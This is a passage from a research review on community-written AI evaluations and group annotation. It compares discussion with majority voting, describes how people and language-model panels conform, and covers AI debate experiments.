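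Each writer wrote questions independently, with a coordinator to answer queries and give feedback. Language experts rejected questions that were too general or sounded like a textbook. Samiksha therefore lets communities influence the content of a test without relying on peer interaction.

Native speakers judged answers from 14 models, scoring some one at a time for content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge, and comparing others in pairs. The gap between the best and worst models was widest for local knowledge, at 0.30 on a three-point scale, compared with 0.26 for language. Some answers to Bengali questions recommended payment services used in Bangladesh, which would not help a user in India. The models had no information about the user's location, so a better answer might have begun by asking for it.

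Local evaluators ranked the models differently depending on how they judged the answers. GPT-5 came last when they scored answers one at a time, but was among the top three when they compared answers in pairs. Its answers tended to be long and full of jargon, and a long answer may contain more faults to mark down but look more complete beside a shorter one. Only 0.25 points separated first and last place in the scoring, so small differences in how people used the scale could also move a model several places.

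Community members also cannot judge everything that matters. In an earlier pilot, evaluators without specialist training found it hard to tell whether answers were factually correct. Bhat and colleagues therefore asked evaluators whether they would trust an answer, check it first or want an expert to check it. Their responses show how users might react, but a convincing answer with the wrong dose of a medicine could still score well. The project also used expert evaluators and held workshops with civil society organisations to align the criteria with good practice in each field.

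Weval, another platform from the Collective Intelligence Project, lets people contribute tests on subjects of their choice. The project hopes Weval will democratize evaluation as Wikipedia "democratized knowledge". Each test, called a blueprint, contains prompts and a rubric for scoring the answers. According to the project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, existing blueprints cover subjects such as mental health safety and regional legal reasoning, and Weval combines the results into leaderboards.

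Combining people's tests is different from having them discuss what a good answer is. Combining tests also requires deciding how to weight them. If one group contributed eight blueprints on law and another contributed two on mental health, a simple average would count law four times as much as mental health. Giving the two subjects equal weight would correct this, but somebody would have to decide that they mattered equally.

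### Who speaks for a community

The people who take part may not represent everyone a system affects. All 12 participants in the Wikibench trial had patrolling experience, and ten patrolled daily. No newcomers helped to label the data, although they are also affected when their first edit is removed because a model flagged it. Newcomers have more reason to worry about false alarms than patrollers, who want to catch damage quickly.

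Organisations that speak for a community can have interests of their own. Of the 14 that advised on Samiksha, seven already ran chatbots and two were developing them. That work gave them useful experience of what people ask, but a group that opposed using chatbots for legal or medical advice might have proposed different tests.

Supporters can reply that developers and crowdworkers are not representative either, and that a public process at least allows others to object. Wikibench's participants said that their dataset was not a representative sample and wrote that any wider use on Wikipedia should first have a strong consensus. But a public process does not help people who never hear of it. A team could recruit newcomers directly, or record enough about the annotators for others to reweight their labels, as in jury learning.

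### Active members and visible names

Even within a representative group, a few people may have most of the influence. Wikibench shows who gave each label, and its participants ranged from an editor with about 900 edits to one with 48,000. One participant worried that if the "big guys" chose a label, "maybe the small guys will follow". The first annotator also has an advantage, because the primary label stays unless somebody changes it.

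Kuo and colleagues found that no one strongly dominated the labelling. All 12 participants exceeded the required 50 labels, and half gave more than 150. But these figures measure activity, and a respected editor could sway many decisions with only a few labels. Participants mostly liked the process. One said it had helped discussion to show exactly where editors agreed and to prevent any one user from forcing the primary label.

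The design partly protects independent judgement, because a patroller who labels an edit while reviewing it learns of a conflict only after submitting a label. But many labels in the trial came through the pages that display everyone's answers. Hiding names and labels on those pages until an editor had answered would keep the first judgement independent and still allow discussion afterwards.

### Pay, time and distress

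Community evaluation can also become a way to get unpaid work from people whom a bad system already harms. The civil society representatives who advised on Samiksha were not paid, although the people who wrote the questions were. On Wikipedia, volunteers would do the work. Editors told Kuo and colleagues that Wikilabels had failed to attract lasting use partly because patrollers had to go to another website to repeat a judgement they had already made.

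Wikibench reduces this burden by collecting labels during normal patrolling, and some participants declined payment because they saw the study as part of their volunteer work. Several also valued the contact with other patrollers. But the study lasted one paid week with daily quotas, so it doesn't show whether volunteers would keep discussing edits for months. Organisers could instead pay everyone. On the bridging benchmark's schedule of 17 hours a week for ten weeks, at $15 an hour, base pay came to $2,550 per annotator, before bonuses and the cost of a skilled person to run the meetings.

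Pay does not remove the distress of reading abuse, and people from the targeted group may find it hardest. One annotator on the bridging benchmark said anti-queer comments bothered them, and another called the experience at times "disillusioning and demoralizing". Schmer-Galunder and colleagues found that letting annotators decide how many hours they worked helped. One annotator would also have liked more compassionate comments among the hostile ones. Adding them would make the work easier but would also change the mix of comments the benchmark uses to score models.

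## Does discussion beat a vote by the same people?

Discussion is worth paying for only if it produces better labels than the same money would buy from annotators working separately. Most of the experiments described above compared people after a discussion with the same people before it, or with individuals working alone. But a project without discussion would usually hire several people and take a vote rather than rely on one person's first answer.

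A fair test would give both methods the same resources. Researchers would randomly assign annotators to discuss or to work separately, and collect a first label from everyone. The discussion groups would then talk and answer again, while the others reviewed the items alone for about as long. The researchers would combine each side's final labels by the same rule and score them against answers that neither side had helped produce. They would also compare costs, because if discussion takes three times as long per person, the same budget would pay for three times as many separate labels. Each study below meets some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

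### How annotators change without discussion

The second look matters because annotators change with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people identify which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, were used in AI-generated dialogues where someone tries to influence a teenager. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then 174 or 175 others, then the first 30 again from scratch. They could ask general questions at a session after the first round, but nobody discussed a particular dialogue there.

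On the repeat round, the average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, and average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Annotators kept only about 65% of their earlier choices of technique. The psychologists and communication experts also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, 3.27 per dialogue, up from 2.28. A language model matched the annotators' majority labels on other dialogues slightly better when given 30 examples from the repeat round than when given examples from the first round (an overlap of 0.536 compared with 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match).

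If the team had held a discussion halfway through, a before-and-after comparison would have made all of these changes look like effects of the discussion. The rise in certainty would have been especially misleading, because agreement between annotators barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327, which could be due to chance). The dialogues have no answer key, so the later labels may not have been more accurate.

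### Five annotators, with and without discussion

Discussion beats a vote only if the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of independence. Suppose five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. By the arithmetic behind Condorcet's theorem, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. Now suppose they discuss every item until all five agree, and the agreed label is right 80% of the time. A before-and-after study would show each annotator improving by ten points, but the project's labels would be worse, because five people who always agree provide no more information than one. If the annotators had reached 80% and still made independent mistakes, their vote would have been right 94.2% of the time.

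On harder items, discussion can beat the vote. If each of the five annotators is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 31.7% of the time, but at least one annotator is right on 92.2% of items (1 − 0.6⁵). Suppose a group with at least one correct member reaches the correct answer in a share *s* of cases, and a group with none stays wrong. Discussion then beats the vote if 0.922 × *s* is greater than 0.317, so *s* must be above 34%. When each annotator is right 70% of the time, *s* must be above 84%.

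| | Each annotator right 70% of the time | Each annotator right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| At least one of the five is right | 99.8% | 92.2% |
| *s* needed to match a vote of five | 84% | 34% |
| Vote of fifteen | 95.0% | 21.3% |
| *s* needed to match a vote of fifteen | 95% | 23% |

A vote of fifteen costs the same as a discussion that takes three times as long as separate labelling. On the easier items, discussion has almost no chance of beating this larger vote. On the harder ones, the extra annotators make the vote worse, so collecting more separate labels does not solve the problem.

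### Logic puzzles in large groups

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested discussion on 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns, in 33 groups averaging 59 people. Each group received one problem. Visitors first thought about it in silence and wrote down an answer five times, about a minute apart. They then talked with their immediate neighbours, at most eight people each, for ten minutes and kept recording their answers. The silent phase let everyone reconsider their answer several times before the discussion, but no group stayed silent throughout for comparison.

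In one puzzle, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at John, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. The share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84% after discussion. On a second puzzle, about the prices of a sweet and a baguette, it rose from 41% to 91%.

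At the end of the silent phase, the correct answer had a majority in only 2 of the 13 groups that worked on these puzzles. After discussion, it had a majority in all 13. A vote on the silent answers would have failed in the other 11 groups, some of which had dozens of voters. These groups match the conditions of the 40% column, and almost anyone can check the argument for the correct answer once they hear it.

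Mercier and Claidière also re-examined an earlier experiment with groups of 11 to 25 people, some of whom could see their neighbours' answers but not talk. Performance improved faster among those who could talk, so hearing arguments evidently helped more than seeing other people's answers. Of the 12 groups that discussed the problem, 3 had a majority for the correct answer before the discussion and all 12 did afterwards.

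### Factual estimates

Results were less consistent for questions of fact. Mercier and Claidière asked some groups how many lifts the Empire State Building has (73) and others how many goals teams scored at the 2010 World Cup (145). Most people guessed too few lifts. Discussion raised their estimates, and the average became more accurate in all six groups. On the World Cup question, the average person's error fell from 96 goals to 52 after discussion, but the error of the group's average fell in two groups and rose in the other two. Discussion had mainly moved extreme guesses closer to the others, and averaging would have cancelled those out without it. Lorenz and colleagues had found the same pattern in Zurich.

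Mercier and Claidière describe an experiment in which small-group discussion beat averaging separate answers, but only when the researchers combined several groups' answers. A live crowd of 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone, talked in groups of five for one minute per question to agree on an answer, and then answered alone again. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 people's first answers, so adding more individuals would not have closed the gap. The agreed answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the averages of five or ten separate people.

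The design also addressed two other explanations for the gain. The crowd answered eight questions twice but discussed only four of them. On the other four, a second attempt reduced the error of the crowd's average by less than 3%, so the chance to think again explains little of the gain. A plain average is also a weak baseline, because a few wild guesses can distort it. But the groups' answers were also more accurate than those from seven rules for combining the members' first estimates, including the median and an average weighted by confidence.

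Keeping the groups apart also mattered. Discussion made the answers within each group more alike but moved the groups further from each other. Taking each revised answer from a different group gave an average error about 26% lower than taking the same number of answers from the same few groups. A project could have several small panels discuss the same item separately and then combine their answers.

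### Why the groups' estimates improved

A group can reach an estimate by combining its members' guesses or by reasoning together. Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could, for example, drop the highest and lowest guesses and average the other two, which gives 350 metres. Or they could set their guesses aside and reason that the tower is about as tall as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high, which also gives 350. A computer could combine the guesses without any discussion, but reasoning together can bring in information that none of the guesses contained.

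In the first study of *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 125 groups of four discussed general-knowledge questions in online chat rooms. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of the same four people's first guesses. Groups that broke the problem into parts tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20).

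The second study randomly assigned 60 groups to one of two instructions. Groups told to break the problem into parts did better than groups told to share and combine their numbers. Their agreed answers beat 73% of the members' first estimates, compared with 63% in the other groups. The main difference in error was only just statistically significant, and its estimated size was small and imprecise.

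The third study comes closest to the fair test. All 160 participants learned to break problems into parts, but half worked in groups of four and half worked alone, typing out their reasoning. Everyone then answered again privately. On the questions they had worked through, errors fell more among people who had talked. On the other questions, the two halves improved about equally. The solo workers had learned the same method and also answered twice, so neither explains the difference. The groups also used more phrases such as "too little" and "too much", which suggests that members were correcting each other's intermediate figures. But the study compared individuals' final answers, not a group's answer with the average of four people who had used the method alone.

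### False posts on social media

Jia, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared discussion directly with a vote in *Collaboration, crowdsourcing, and misinformation*. They asked Stanford students to judge whether social media posts about health, civics and science were true or false. They randomly assigned 124 students to work alone and others to 40 groups of three, which discussed each post and gave a joint verdict. They then simulated votes by drawing 1,000 random sets of three from the students who had worked alone.

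| | All posts | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 76.0% | 82.1% | 69.8% |
| Discussion groups | 80.3% | 89.5% | 71.0% |
| Simulated majority of three | 83.8% | 90.1% | 77.5% |

The groups were significantly better than individuals at spotting false posts, but a vote of three people who never met (last row) did at least as well. The overall gap of 3.5 points in favour of voting is not statistically significant. Based on the reported spread of the groups' scores, the 95% interval runs from about half a point in favour of discussion to 7.6 points in favour of voting, so a large advantage for discussion is unlikely in this setting. The students who worked alone did not get a second look at the posts, and a second look would have been more likely to help the vote than to hurt it.

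The groups did beat a second simulation, 80.3% to 45.7%, but that simulation counted a set of three people as right only if all three were right. This is a weak comparison, because no sensible project would combine labels this way, and three independent people who are each right 76% of the time would all be right on only 44% of posts.

The high individual scores help explain the result. A vote works well when each person is right 76% of the time, and the table above suggests that discussion must almost always spread the correct answer to match it. Jia and colleagues note that students may be better than the general public at spotting misinformation. On posts that fool most people, the vote would lose its advantage.

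### Eye scans and a circular comparison

In medicine, the reference label often comes from discussion among specialists. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues studied retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs on a five-step severity scale, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they all agreed. Earlier work on the same kind of AI system had used a majority vote as the reference.

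Measured against the consensus, the individual specialists caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of cases of moderate or worse disease. The three specialists' majority vote caught 88.1%, so the remaining 11.9% emerged only in discussion. But this comparison is circular because the consensus is both a method under test and the standard used for scoring, which gives it 100% by definition. Whenever the discussion overturned the vote, the vote counts as wrong, even if one confident specialist talked two correct colleagues out of their view. A neutral test would need evidence from outside the panel, such as a different kind of scan or the later course of the disease.

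The reasons for the disagreements suggest that many of the corrections were real. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases in which the ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus. The most common causes of disagreement were missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), at 36%, and artefacts such as dust on the lens, at 20%. A colleague can point out a bulge that the others missed. Dust spots recur across many photographs, so several doctors can misread them in the same way, and a vote does not remove errors they share.

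Other changes came from clarifying definitions. The official scale did not make clear, for example, whether numerous haemorrhages in one photograph meant moderate or severe disease, and the three specialists agreed on more precise boundaries as they worked. Another panel might have chosen different boundaries and been just as consistent. The 11.9% therefore probably includes both corrected mistakes and changes that resulted from the new boundaries.

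The choice of reference also affected how much the model appeared to improve when the developers raised the resolution of its input images. Its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose by less than 1% against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. The discussion did not involve the model, so its closer match with the consensus suggests that the specialists had recorded fine details that the vote missed. This check is not fully independent, because the developers had chosen the model's settings using other photographs graded by the same procedure. They used discussion only for these 3,737 tuning photographs and the 1,958 evaluation photographs, not for the more than 1.6 million training photographs.

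### Deciding when to pay for a discussion

Discussion takes much longer than labelling alone. On Ho and Yin's dog photographs, one discussed label could take as long as almost nine separate ones. But collecting more separate labels would not have brought the vote's error down to the level that pairs reached, because most people working alone were wrong on roughly a fifth of the photographs.

Discussion may waste time on some items. To decide when to pay for it, Tang and colleagues use a constrained Markov decision process, which models a series of decisions where each depends only on the current situation and the total cost must stay within a budget. The method weighs the gain in quality against the extra cost and the added correlation between answers. In their tests, it gave better overall value than the alternatives.

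A simplified example shows why the best choice can change as labels come in. Suppose a separate label is right 70% of the time, and a pair that discusses the item always agrees and is right 80% of the time. If four separate labels have split two to two, a pair would then label the item correctly 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three more separate labels and 83.7% for five more. The pair is the better choice if it costs as much as three separate labels, but not if it costs as much as five.

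If the first four labels agree, the odds that they are right are about 30 to 1. Even if a pair then discussed the item and reached the opposite answer, the odds would only fall to about 7 to 1, so the label would stay the same and the money spent on the discussion would be wasted. But this calculation assumes that annotators are right 70% of the time on every item. On an item that misleads most people, four annotators can easily agree on the wrong label, and a procedure that skips unanimous items will never send it for discussion.

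### Which items to discuss

*Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* uses a probabilistic model to identify three faults of voting that a successful discussion reduces. A vote can count the same evidence several times, as when four annotators rely on the same misleading word. It gives equal weight to people with unequal evidence, such as the one annotator who has checked the source. It also misses facts that matter only in combination if different people hold them. But the model also has four exceptions, where discussion makes the majority less reliable, always by worsening the first fault. For example, if one annotator mentions the misleading word and the others start relying on it, more votes rest on the same weak evidence.

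Discussion also needs people who make different mistakes. Researchers can test this with language models because, unlike people, they can be copied. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had groups of three small models estimate the number of disks in a jar and rate research papers. Groups of models from three different companies reached more accurate answers than the average of their own first answers, but groups of three copies of one model did not. The best single model beat the mixed groups on both tasks, but it was Google's for the jar and Anthropic's for the papers, so nobody could have safely picked it in advance. Annotators with the same training and the same misreading may gain as little from discussion as the copies did.

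The evidence favours discussion for items that most annotators get wrong but whose answer somebody can demonstrate, such as a logic puzzle, an overlooked spot on a scan or the meaning of "K-12". For numerical estimates, the best results came from several small groups that discussed separately. Voting is better when most annotators are already right, as the students were about false posts, because it does at least as well and takes less time.

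Some items suit neither discussion nor voting. *The more the merrier?* reports that larger groups of people who never interact may not do better on complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate. On those same problems, a group member with the correct answer is also least likely to persuade the others. The evidence on value judgements is even weaker. Mercier and Claidière included two questions of this kind, one of which asked how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work, but could draw no strong conclusion from the results.

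A close vote is only a weak sign that an item needs discussion. Five independent annotators split three to two on 58% of items when each is right 40% of the time, but also on 44% of items when each is right 70% of the time. A project could learn more by running a pilot on items with checked answers and recording how often the majority is wrong and how often a correct minority persuades the rest. It could then use those two figures to tell which side of the thresholds above its items fall on.

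## How groups change judgements of model outputs

Annotators who change a label after contact with peers may have learned something, or may only be fitting in. Both increase agreement, so the final labels look the same either way. The difference is especially important when people judge AI outputs, because there is often no short proof that one answer is better than another.

### Learning from peers and fitting in

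People may move towards a group's answer because they think the group probably knows something (informational influence) or because they want to win approval or avoid rejection (normative influence). *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to work from 1955. An annotator who thinks "five people saw a problem here, so I probably missed one" is under informational influence, even if nobody gave a reason and all five misread the item.

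*Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* distinguishes compliance, in which people state the group's position but keep their own belief, from acceptance, in which they adopt the group's belief. Experimenters can separate the two by comparing what people say in front of a group with what they answer in private. The study's participants conformed in both settings.

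Suppose 100 annotators privately label a chatbot's answer safe, then hear a group call it unsafe. If 40 of them say "unsafe" aloud but only 25 write it on a private form afterwards, about 15 went along with the group without changing their minds. If 5 in every 100 annotators who didn't hear the group also change their label on a second look, the group persuaded about 20 of the 25.

*Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* describes two further signs, in an experiment with 60 people who made estimates alongside a partner. It measures how far each person gave way:

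revision = distance moved towards the partner / original distance between the two answers

An annotator who rates an answer 2 out of 10, sees a partner's 8 and changes to 5 has a revision of 0.5, because they moved 3 points of a 6-point gap. If people revise more when they were initially unsure, they are probably using the partner's rating as information. If they revise more after the partner gave way to them on the previous item, they are probably returning a favour, since that concession is no evidence about the current item.

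Researchers can also control what the group says. Venerina and colleagues put one real participant in a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers to moral dilemmas. The participant spoke third from last, then wrote an answer on an individual form. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so this design can show that the group shifted people's answers but not whether it improved them. Factual questions with known answers can show whether people became more accurate, though not why they changed their answers. The review *Majority rules* concentrates on experiments in which people answer privately, some answers are better than others, and in some cases accuracy is rewarded, because people have less reason to fit in under those conditions.

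### Few experiments on rating chatbot answers together

Few experiments appear to have people rate a chatbot's answers as a group. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people who saw a score before rating a chatbot's replies gave ratings that were closer to that score, and generally more consistent, than people who saw none. The score came without a peer's reasons, so the experiment shows only that seeing a number can make ratings more consistent without adding evidence.

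In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025), groups discussed which text a machine had written. Ten of the groups had a chatbot to improve their discussion and the others did not, so the comparison tests the effect of the chatbot, not of peers. The larger experiments cover related tasks: judging claims that AI systems argue about, grading search results and spotting deepfake videos.

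### Judging claims argued by AI systems

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the judges do better after talking to each other.

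The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technical developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three rounds.

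The five experiments had 507 participants. Each person chose a statement, gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, read the arguments and answered again. In one experiment, people then joined an online chat with two to four participants. A coordinator posted neutral prompts and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Everyone then answered a third time individually, and did not have to agree.

The percentages for this experiment correspond to 127 people:

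| Stage | People with the right answer | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 66 | 52.0% | 56.3 |
| After reading the debate | 80 | 63.0% | 65.8 |
| After discussion | 79 | 62.2% | 71.1 |

The rise after reading is probably real, although it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.118). In a separate experiment without discussion, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Across the three experiments in which people read a debate and answered the same question again, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one.

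Discussion changed only 13 people's answers, six for the better and seven for the worse. A rough calculation that treats participants as independent gives a 95% interval for the change in accuracy from a loss of about six points to a gain of about five, so a large benefit is unlikely in this setting. Confidence still rose by another five points. The pattern was stronger when people questioned a single AI advocate instead of reading a debate. Their confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4, while their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

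The conditions limited how much discussion could help. Everyone in a chat had just read the same debate, and the rules barred outside sources, so few people had evidence that the others lacked. Someone who knew the right answer could not demonstrate it, as a person can with the four-card problem. Because people gave their final answers individually, they had little reason to pretend to agree, and there is no sign that many gave way to the others. But a project that used confidence after discussion to measure label quality would have wrongly concluded that the labels had improved.

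### Votes by people who never met

Carro and colleagues report their highest human accuracy for voting, although they did not run a separate voting experiment. They sorted people from three of the experiments into 72 artificial groups of three who had read the same debate, then combined the answers they had given before any discussion. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 33 groups (45.8%) before the debate and 47 (65.3%) after it.

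Weighting votes by confidence can help only if confident people are more often right, as they were here. Across the experiments with and without discussion, people who had read a debate gave correct answers 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85. Still, the weighted vote was correct in only two more groups than the plain vote.

Both increases are differences between a vote before the debate and a vote after it, so they mainly measure the effect of reading the debate. Voting itself added less. Individuals in the three experiments were right 58.6% of the time after reading. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three independent people with that accuracy will be right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the artificial groups achieved.

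The 65.3% for weighted voting also can't be compared directly with the 62.2% after discussion, because the first is a share of groups and the second a share of individuals. The figures come from partly different sets of people, and the standard error of the group figure is nearly six points. A fair test would compare votes taken in each chat room before and after the discussion. Only 13 of the 127 people changed their answers, so those votes would probably have differed little.

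### Search results and the reward for agreeing

People have graded search results in large numbers for much longer than they have graded chatbots' answers. *On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment* (Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov, 2015) describes a game for 98 people who had passed a search engine's entrance exam for graders. Players graded printed web pages on a six-step scale of relevance to a query. Each then met a partner who had graded the same pages, and the two tried to agree. If they could not, a third player decided. The researchers scored the players' grades against those of volunteers who knew the topic well.

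In the standard game, 16 novices gave the right grade 43.5% of the time on their own, and after discussion and refereeing, 53.6% of grades were right. In a version without discussion, the researchers picked one of the two conflicting grades at random, and accuracy was 42.4%. A random pick is a weak baseline, and the referee also added a third opinion, which a vote could have used just as well.

Megorskaya and colleagues conclude that communication helps people learn the job, but their figures for first grades give this little support. Players who had discussed pages for eight rounds were 43.5% accurate on their own, compared with 42.4% for players who never had. Ho and Yin likewise found that discussion did not improve the labels people later gave alone.

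Another version of the game came close to testing conformity. In the standard game, players could win by matching either their partners or the experts. In this version, the researchers mentioned only matching partners, and two of the 16 players secretly encouraged the others to give every page the same grade. First grades were about as accurate as before, at 45.3%, but discussion raised accuracy only to 49.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. Players called a referee for 6.2% of pages, compared with 20.8% in the standard game. Some later admitted trying to guess their partner's grade instead of judging the page.

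This suggests that people discuss less usefully when they are rewarded only for agreeing, since they can avoid an argument by settling on any answer. The evidence is limited, because the researchers changed the reward and added the instigators at the same time, and the two games did not differ significantly in final accuracy. But many projects monitor annotators by their agreement with each other, which creates a similar incentive. Megorskaya and colleagues recommend telling annotators that somebody also checks their accuracy.

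The study is also one of the few to measure the effect of status. In one game, four experienced moderators replaced the ordinary players as referees. Pairs asked for a ruling on 35.9% of pages, significantly more than in the standard game, but final accuracy was no better, at 51.6%. The researchers think players stopped working out the answer themselves once they could ask an expert. Professional assessors' accuracy rose only from 51.6% to 54.2% after discussion, so the novices had more to gain from talking.

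### Shared marks on deepfake videos

Annotators can influence each other without talking. In *Collab*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that lets viewers draw a box around a suspicious part of a video, name the fault and state their confidence. Ninety people used it for seven days on a mock social network with 240 videos, half of them fake. One group saw other people's boxes merged into shared regions, another saw each person's boxes separately, and a third saw nobody else's boxes.

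The group with merged boxes identified fakes best, with an F1 score of 0.883, compared with 0.849 for separate boxes and 0.795 for hidden ones. In the results section, only the advantage over hidden boxes is statistically significant, although the paper's introduction describes a significant gain over separate boxes.

Two features of the study make the advantage hard to interpret. People who saw merged boxes had far more practice, annotating 191 videos each on average, compared with 62 for those who saw none. The researchers also set 80% confidence as the threshold for counting an annotation as a verdict of "fake", partly because interviewees used such scores for definite judgements, and partly because the merged-box group scored highest at that threshold. Another threshold might have suited the other groups better.

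Zhang and colleagues then looked for conformity. They measured how much each new box overlapped with the merged regions already on the video, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is a perfect match. The average rose from about 0.05 on the first day to 0.75 on the last. Over the same week, people drew smaller boxes and increasingly chose specific labels such as "blurry" and "unnatural skin" over the vague "mismatch". The researchers argue that people who were merely copying would have kept to large boxes and generic labels. They conclude that people used the existing marks as hints about where to look.

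Copying could produce the same pattern. If a few careful annotators draw small boxes with specific labels, anyone who copies their work will produce similar boxes and labels. Overlap was also bound to start low because there were few boxes to match on the first day. The answer key records whether a video is fake but not where the fault is, so it cannot be used to check whether people converged on the right spot. In interviews, some participants said they looked at others' marks only after finishing their own, but the tool displayed the marks from the start. Zhang and colleagues call for a stricter test in which people annotate alone before they see anyone else's work.

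Chats were associated with higher confidence in Carro's experiment, but people who saw merged boxes were less confident on average (86.9%) than people who saw nobody else's boxes (93.4%). The tool coloured disputed regions red, which may have lowered confidence by reminding people that others disagreed.

### Panels of language models

Researchers can control a panel of language models more tightly than a group of people. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judge the same debates. In the instructions, they gave two copies a true general belief about the topic and the third a false one, or the reverse. After the debate, the majority was right in 92.6% of panels where most copies held the true belief, and in 7.6% of panels where most held the false one. The overall accuracy of about 50% therefore results from the design, and the informative figure is how much discussion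 changed it.

When the copies had to reach consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Of the 386 panels, 24 went from right to wrong and five went from wrong to right. Part of this fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted as wrong the roughly 16 panels that never agreed. Those panels could account for up to two thirds of the 24 that went from right to wrong.

The pattern of switching is better evidence of conformity. Without a consensus rule, copies in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for copies in the majority. Some difference is reasonable, since a copy in the minority reads two opposing arguments. With the rule, minority copies switched 53.8% of the time and majority copies 5.1%. An instruction to agree adds no evidence about the question, so the extra switching by minority copies looks like conformity.

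Confidence did little to stop copies in the minority from giving way to the majority. Those with the true belief were more confident than those with the false one (81.5 and 78.7) but gave way more often (29.3% and 21.1%), though the difference in how often they gave way could be due to chance after statistical correction. The copies' confidence depended mainly on whether an answer fitted the belief in their instructions, which added ten points, while being correct added only 3.5.

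Discussion raised individual accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from five different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. In the mixed panels, correct minorities gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and mistaken minorities corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. In the panels of copies, correct minorities gave up their answer 16.5% of the time and mistaken minorities corrected theirs 8.6% of the time.

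Variety itself may not have been the cause. The models in the mixed panels also had invented personal backgrounds, such as a religion and a political party, and the planted false beliefs took hold less well in them. These panels may therefore have contained more models that could still give the right answer and explain it. Carro and colleagues did not test a vote by mixed panels, so discussion may not have been the best way to use them.

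*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) controls the group more tightly by fixing what a model's peers say. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model endorsed a falsehood 14.2% of the time with no peers, 9.0% after peers who were all correct and 32.6% after peers who were all wrong. Wrong peers changed the rate more, but they also had more answers to change, because most of the model's answers without peers were not false. On net, correct peers removed more than a third of the false answers, while wrong peers made about a fifth of the others false.

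Agreement among models can also reflect real improvement. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had groups of three models discuss and rate research papers, then asked each model for a private rating. These private ratings were closer to the human experts' verdicts than the models' first ratings were. The models no longer had to agree, so the improvement was not just a compromise to reach a joint answer.

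Results from model panels may not carry over to people. Shao recreated human discussions of the four-card problem with models, giving each model one participant's first answer. Across 98 groups, the models reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 percentage points in one mode and 44 in another. The gap was just as large in the 45 groups matched for participation, so silent participants do not explain it. The models' consensus also did not predict their accuracy. A team that used these models to predict how annotators would behave would expect far too much agreement.

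### One person with two models

Carro and colleagues also placed 105 people in chats with two language models, without telling them what their partners were. Each model argued for one of the two statements. 57 people (54.3%) had the right answer after reading the debate and 60 (57.1%) had it after the chat, a rise that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 71.1 to 76.1.

In these chats, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 88.4% for models with a true general belief and from 32.6% to 24.4% for those with a false one. People changed their answers less often, and slightly more of them moved towards the truth than away from it. However, the researchers had given the two models in each chat opposite general beliefs, and the models' answers matched in only about a third of the chats. The experiment therefore mostly shows how people respond to models that disagree with each other,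 and gives little evidence of how they would respond to a majority made up of models.

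## Do questions written together test models better?

The experiments on discussion and voting mostly gave people items that already existed. Someone also has to write the items, and the writers can work alone, comment on each other's drafts or meet to write together. One set of questions could be better than another in at least five ways:

- Fewer of its reference answers are wrong.
- Its questions are harder for current models.
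- It covers more topics or skills.
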